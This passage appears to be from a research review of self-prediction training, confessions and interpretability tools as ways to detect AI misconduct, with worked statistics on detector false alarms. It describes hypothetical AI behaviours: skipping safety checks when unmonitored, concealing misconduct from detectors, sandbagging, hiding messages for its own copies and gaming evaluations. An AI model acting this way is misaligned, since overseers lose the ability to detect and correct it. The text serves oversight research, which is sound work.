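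Interpretability tools have a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a target model's behaviour. Opus saw the conversation and, in some trials, could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the target model's activations. They tested activation decoders, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders on two target models, and none improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

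Such tools had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues think that this fine-tuning leaves traces that the prompt doesn't explain, so an auditor can succeed by looking for anything that seems out of place. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. The tools often detected both the feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

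This experiment tested tools rather than self-reports, but it is a reason for caution about the evidence on hidden objectives, because nearly all of that evidence comes from models with planted behaviours. Pres and colleagues expect their own method to miss rare behaviours, since it rewards a model for describing behaviour that appears during training. They also did not test the model's descriptions on deliberately adversarial prompts.

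### When the model has a reason to conceal

The labels used to train self-prediction come from runs that researchers observe. An agent might skip safety checks only when it believes nobody is monitoring it. If it recognises these runs as tests, it will carry out the checks every time, and the label will be "would carry out the checks". Training will then reward the agent for predicting this, even though the prediction is false in ordinary use. Collecting more labels in the same way would repeat the error.

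Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a secret that they already know. The results so far are mixed. GPT-4.1 learned to admit to objectives that its prompt told it to keep confidential, but a small Qwen model, though trained to confess, almost never did so honestly when its prompt ordered it to claim full compliance. In both experiments, the instruction to conceal came from the prompt. A motive acquired in training might also distort a model's reports, and the observer from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* has not yet been tested on a model with such a motive.

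### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be hard to use when misconduct is rare. In a hypothetical example, a company checks one million conversations, of which 1,000 contain serious misconduct. Its detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 900 | 100 |
| No misconduct | 99,900 | 899,100 |

Only 900 of the 100,800 flags are correct, or about one in 112. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.09% without missing any more cases.

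AUROC does not show this problem. If the detector gives only a yes or a no, and a tie counts as half, its AUROC is 0.90, close to the observer's average of 0.907. A detector that catches 80% of the bad conversations and never raises a false alarm also has an AUROC of 0.90, although the first detector produces 99,900 false alarms. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases across all thresholds, but the company has to pick one threshold, probably one at which false alarms are very rare. AUROC also does not account for how common misconduct is or how much harm a missed case does, and it does not show whether a threshold chosen on test data will give the same false-alarm rate in use.

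Small tests can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is very low. The observer's reward-hacking test had 20 clean cases. A detector that raised no false alarms on 20 such cases could still have an actual false-alarm rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean conversations with no false alarms.

The detector in the example could still help. If the company has time to review 1,000 conversations, it would find about one bad case by sampling at random from the full million and about nine by sampling from those flagged. If it also ran a second detector, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, on the flagged conversations, 810 bad conversations and 9,990 others would remain flagged, so about one in 13 of the remaining conversations would be bad.

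An observer might therefore be most useful alongside an outside monitor, provided that the two make different mistakes. A developer would need to know how many cases the observer catches that the outside monitor misses, and how many false alarms the observer adds, neither of which can be worked out by comparing their average scores.

### Do the reports help anyone do a job?

Zeng and colleagues tested this directly in two applied studies and found small benefits that depended on the setting. In the auditing study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an auditor and tried to provoke unsafe behaviour from a target model in 100 scenarios. In one condition, the target first answered questions about its own uncertainties and weaknesses in the scenario, and the auditor read the answers before it began. The target had no memory of these answers during the audit.

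The auditor tended to draw out slightly more bad behaviour from Llama and Qwen when it had the self-reports, and self-prediction training slightly increased this effect. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit. A separate judge found that only around half of the reports predicted a failure that then occurred. Training on the mixture of question types did not clearly change that proportion.

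The other study was about writing instructions. A model rated chatbot responses for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, using a rubric that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 then revised the rubric over five rounds to bring the ratings closer to human ones, using either the results of each round or the rating model's own account of how it had decided.

For every untrained model, including the proprietary ones, the self-reports were the worse guide. The models described conflicts between the rubric's criteria that were not affecting their ratings. These explanations were plausible but false, and they made Opus's decisions worse by leading it to correct the wrong thing.

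After training, self-reports became the better guide for the best version of each of the three open models. But the researchers tried 13 versions of each model and defined the best as the one where self-reports had the largest advantage, so some of that advantage is probably due to chance. The evidence is stronger for GPT-OSS-20B, where the average over all 13 versions also favoured self-reports.

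An advantage for self-reports also doesn't mean the developer gets better ratings. In one worked example, GPT-OSS-20B rated verbosity. The table gives its mean squared error on new responses, where lower is better.

| | Opus used self-reports | Opus used results |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.813 | 0.427 |
| After training | 0.613 | 2.800 |

For the trained model, revising the rubric from self-reports worked far better than revising it from results, mainly because revising from results worked so badly. The untrained model, without any self-reports, had the lowest error. This is a single run, but it shows why a developer should compare the whole trained system with the best available alternative.

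If an agent confesses after deleting a database, the confession may help with repairs, but it can't prevent the deletion. To prevent harm, software has to hold back an action until the report arrives. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would also block one legitimate action in ten.

### Why not just run the model?

A developer can settle most questions with known answers by running the model instead of asking it about itself. Karvonen and colleagues accept this objection but defend their tests as a proxy. Self-explanations and interpretability tools are most valuable when nothing else can check them, for example when an overseer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Researchers can't measure accuracy on such questions, so they measure it on questions of the same form with known answers. A method that fails on these is unlikely to work on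 the harder ones, and success justifies somewhat more trust only if the causes researchers can isolate by editing a prompt resemble the causes overseers care about. Karvonen and colleagues see some reason for optimism, because the effect of an edit often depends on how the model internally interprets an ambiguous phrase.

Prediction can also be useful when running the model is possible but expensive. A full investigation in their pipeline costs about one or two dollars with Claude Opus, and each edit takes 30 responses to measure. Suppose a developer has 10,000 possible edits, of which 100 matter. Testing them all would take 300,000 responses. If a model correctly flagged 80 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the developer would have 1,070 edits to test. That would take about 32,000 responses, plus 10,000 forecasts. The developer would miss 20 important edits but avoid most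 of the testing, and the remaining tests would expose the false alarms.

Some tests are too dangerous to run, such as giving an agent a real bank account to see whether it makes an unauthorised payment. A simulation is the usual substitute, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. Asking the model to predict its own behaviour avoids the live trial. However, the model will have learned to predict from trials that were safe to run, so its forecast for a dangerous case is an extrapolation that nobody can check in advance. Developers can reasonably withhold access when a model predicts its own misconduct, but a forecast of good behaviour is much weaker grounds for granting access.

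Forecasts also have an advantage when a decision is urgent or a situation can't be repeated. A monitor may have only moments before an agent runs a command, and a developer can't replay a conversation with a real person, because the person would respond differently the second time.

### Where the HarmBench improvement came from

The largest safety improvement in these studies probably came more from ordinary safety training than from self-prediction. Pres and colleagues cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 15.0% to 0.5% with behaviour training, which they liken to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an established technique that uses a model's judgements instead of human ratings.

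The model's stated rules gave the judges a standard to apply, but rules from any other source might have worked as well. The control version that never used the model's rules was slightly better at refusing the requests those rules prohibited. The model's self-description also did not improve along with its safety. The researchers continued ordinary instruction training as well, to stop the model from refusing everything.

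Explanation training also reduced successful attacks, though by less. That method is supposed to change only the model's descriptions, so this reduction looks like a side effect.

The lower attack rate is a real result, whatever caused it. Researchers could test whether self-description contributed by repeating the behaviour training with rules written by a different model. If the attack rate on HarmBench fell just as far, a developer could get the same protection without asking the model to describe itself.

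An accurate description can also improve safety if it leads someone to fix the behaviour it describes. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that accurately describes its policy of refusing a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The policy is bad, but a developer who reads the description knows what to correct.

### Harms from the training and the reports

A clean report can do harm if it leads an overseer to drop other checks. In the example of the million conversations, suppose the model learns to conceal its misconduct, and the detector now flags only 10% of the bad cases, the same rate at which it flags the rest. A clean result then carries no information. An overseer who dropped other checks when the detector caught 90% would now be less safe than before. Zeng and colleagues warn that an unreliable self-report can be worse than none, and recommend checking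 reports with direct tests before acting on them.

The training may also make behaviour worse. In the auditing study, versions of GPT-OSS-20B with self-prediction training received worse alignment ratings than the original, even when the auditor had no self-reports. On scales from 1 to 10, the average rating for cooperating with misuse rose by 0.11, and the rating for deceiving the user unprompted rose by 0.19. The changes are small, and GPT-OSS was the exception among the three models. Because the comparison was with the original model, it can't separate the effect of self-prediction training from that of fine-tuning in general.

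A model's self-knowledge can also help people or models evade oversight. Zeng and colleagues note that a report that helps an auditor understand a refusal could also help an attacker get around the refusal. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping such reports private, but that doesn't stop the model from using its self-knowledge to evade oversight.

Binder and colleagues describe several ways in which a model might use knowledge of itself to evade oversight. Developers sometimes limit what a model knows about its evaluations so that it can't prepare for them, but a model with detailed knowledge of its own habits and the gaps in its knowledge might still work out how they are testing it. Overseers might also question copies of a model separately and look for contradictions, but this could fail if the copies can predict each other's answers. And a model that knows how it interprets text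 might write messages that only its copies would understand.

The models that Binder and colleagues trained were not clearly better at deliberately underperforming or hiding messages than at coordinating. This is reassuring about training on simple properties of short outputs, but it is weaker evidence about later methods, which cover many more kinds of question. Observer training, one of these later methods, may also spread self-knowledge to the role that acts.

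The incentive to evade would be more direct if a developer lowered the assistant's reward whenever the observer reported misconduct. The assistant could avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the observer doesn't report. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the reports this way. It suggests exploring instead whether developers could train both roles together from the start of post-training, so that the observer keeps up with changes in the assistant.

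Keeping the reports out of the reward may not remove the pressure entirely. If a developer releases the first version of a model that the observer doesn't flag, that version might be well behaved, or it might be one the observer can't read. The second outcome becomes more likely as the developer tries more versions.

### Use by AI developers

OpenAI has trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess, so at least one large developer has tried a form of trained self-report on an advanced model. That experiment doesn't establish that OpenAI relies on confessions to decide whether to release a model or to monitor one in use.

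According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of being tested, reasoning about whoever is grading the model, and unexpressed negative emotions. These tools differ from trained self-reports, but their results are also hard to check because nobody knows the correct answers to such questions. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

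A cautious developer could treat such output as a source of leads and confirm each one by experiment. Even then, the tool is useful only if it produces leads that a cheaper method would not. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's behaviour, including the Russian replies to English prompts. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Trained self-reports should have to outperform this kind of guessing before a developer pays for the training.
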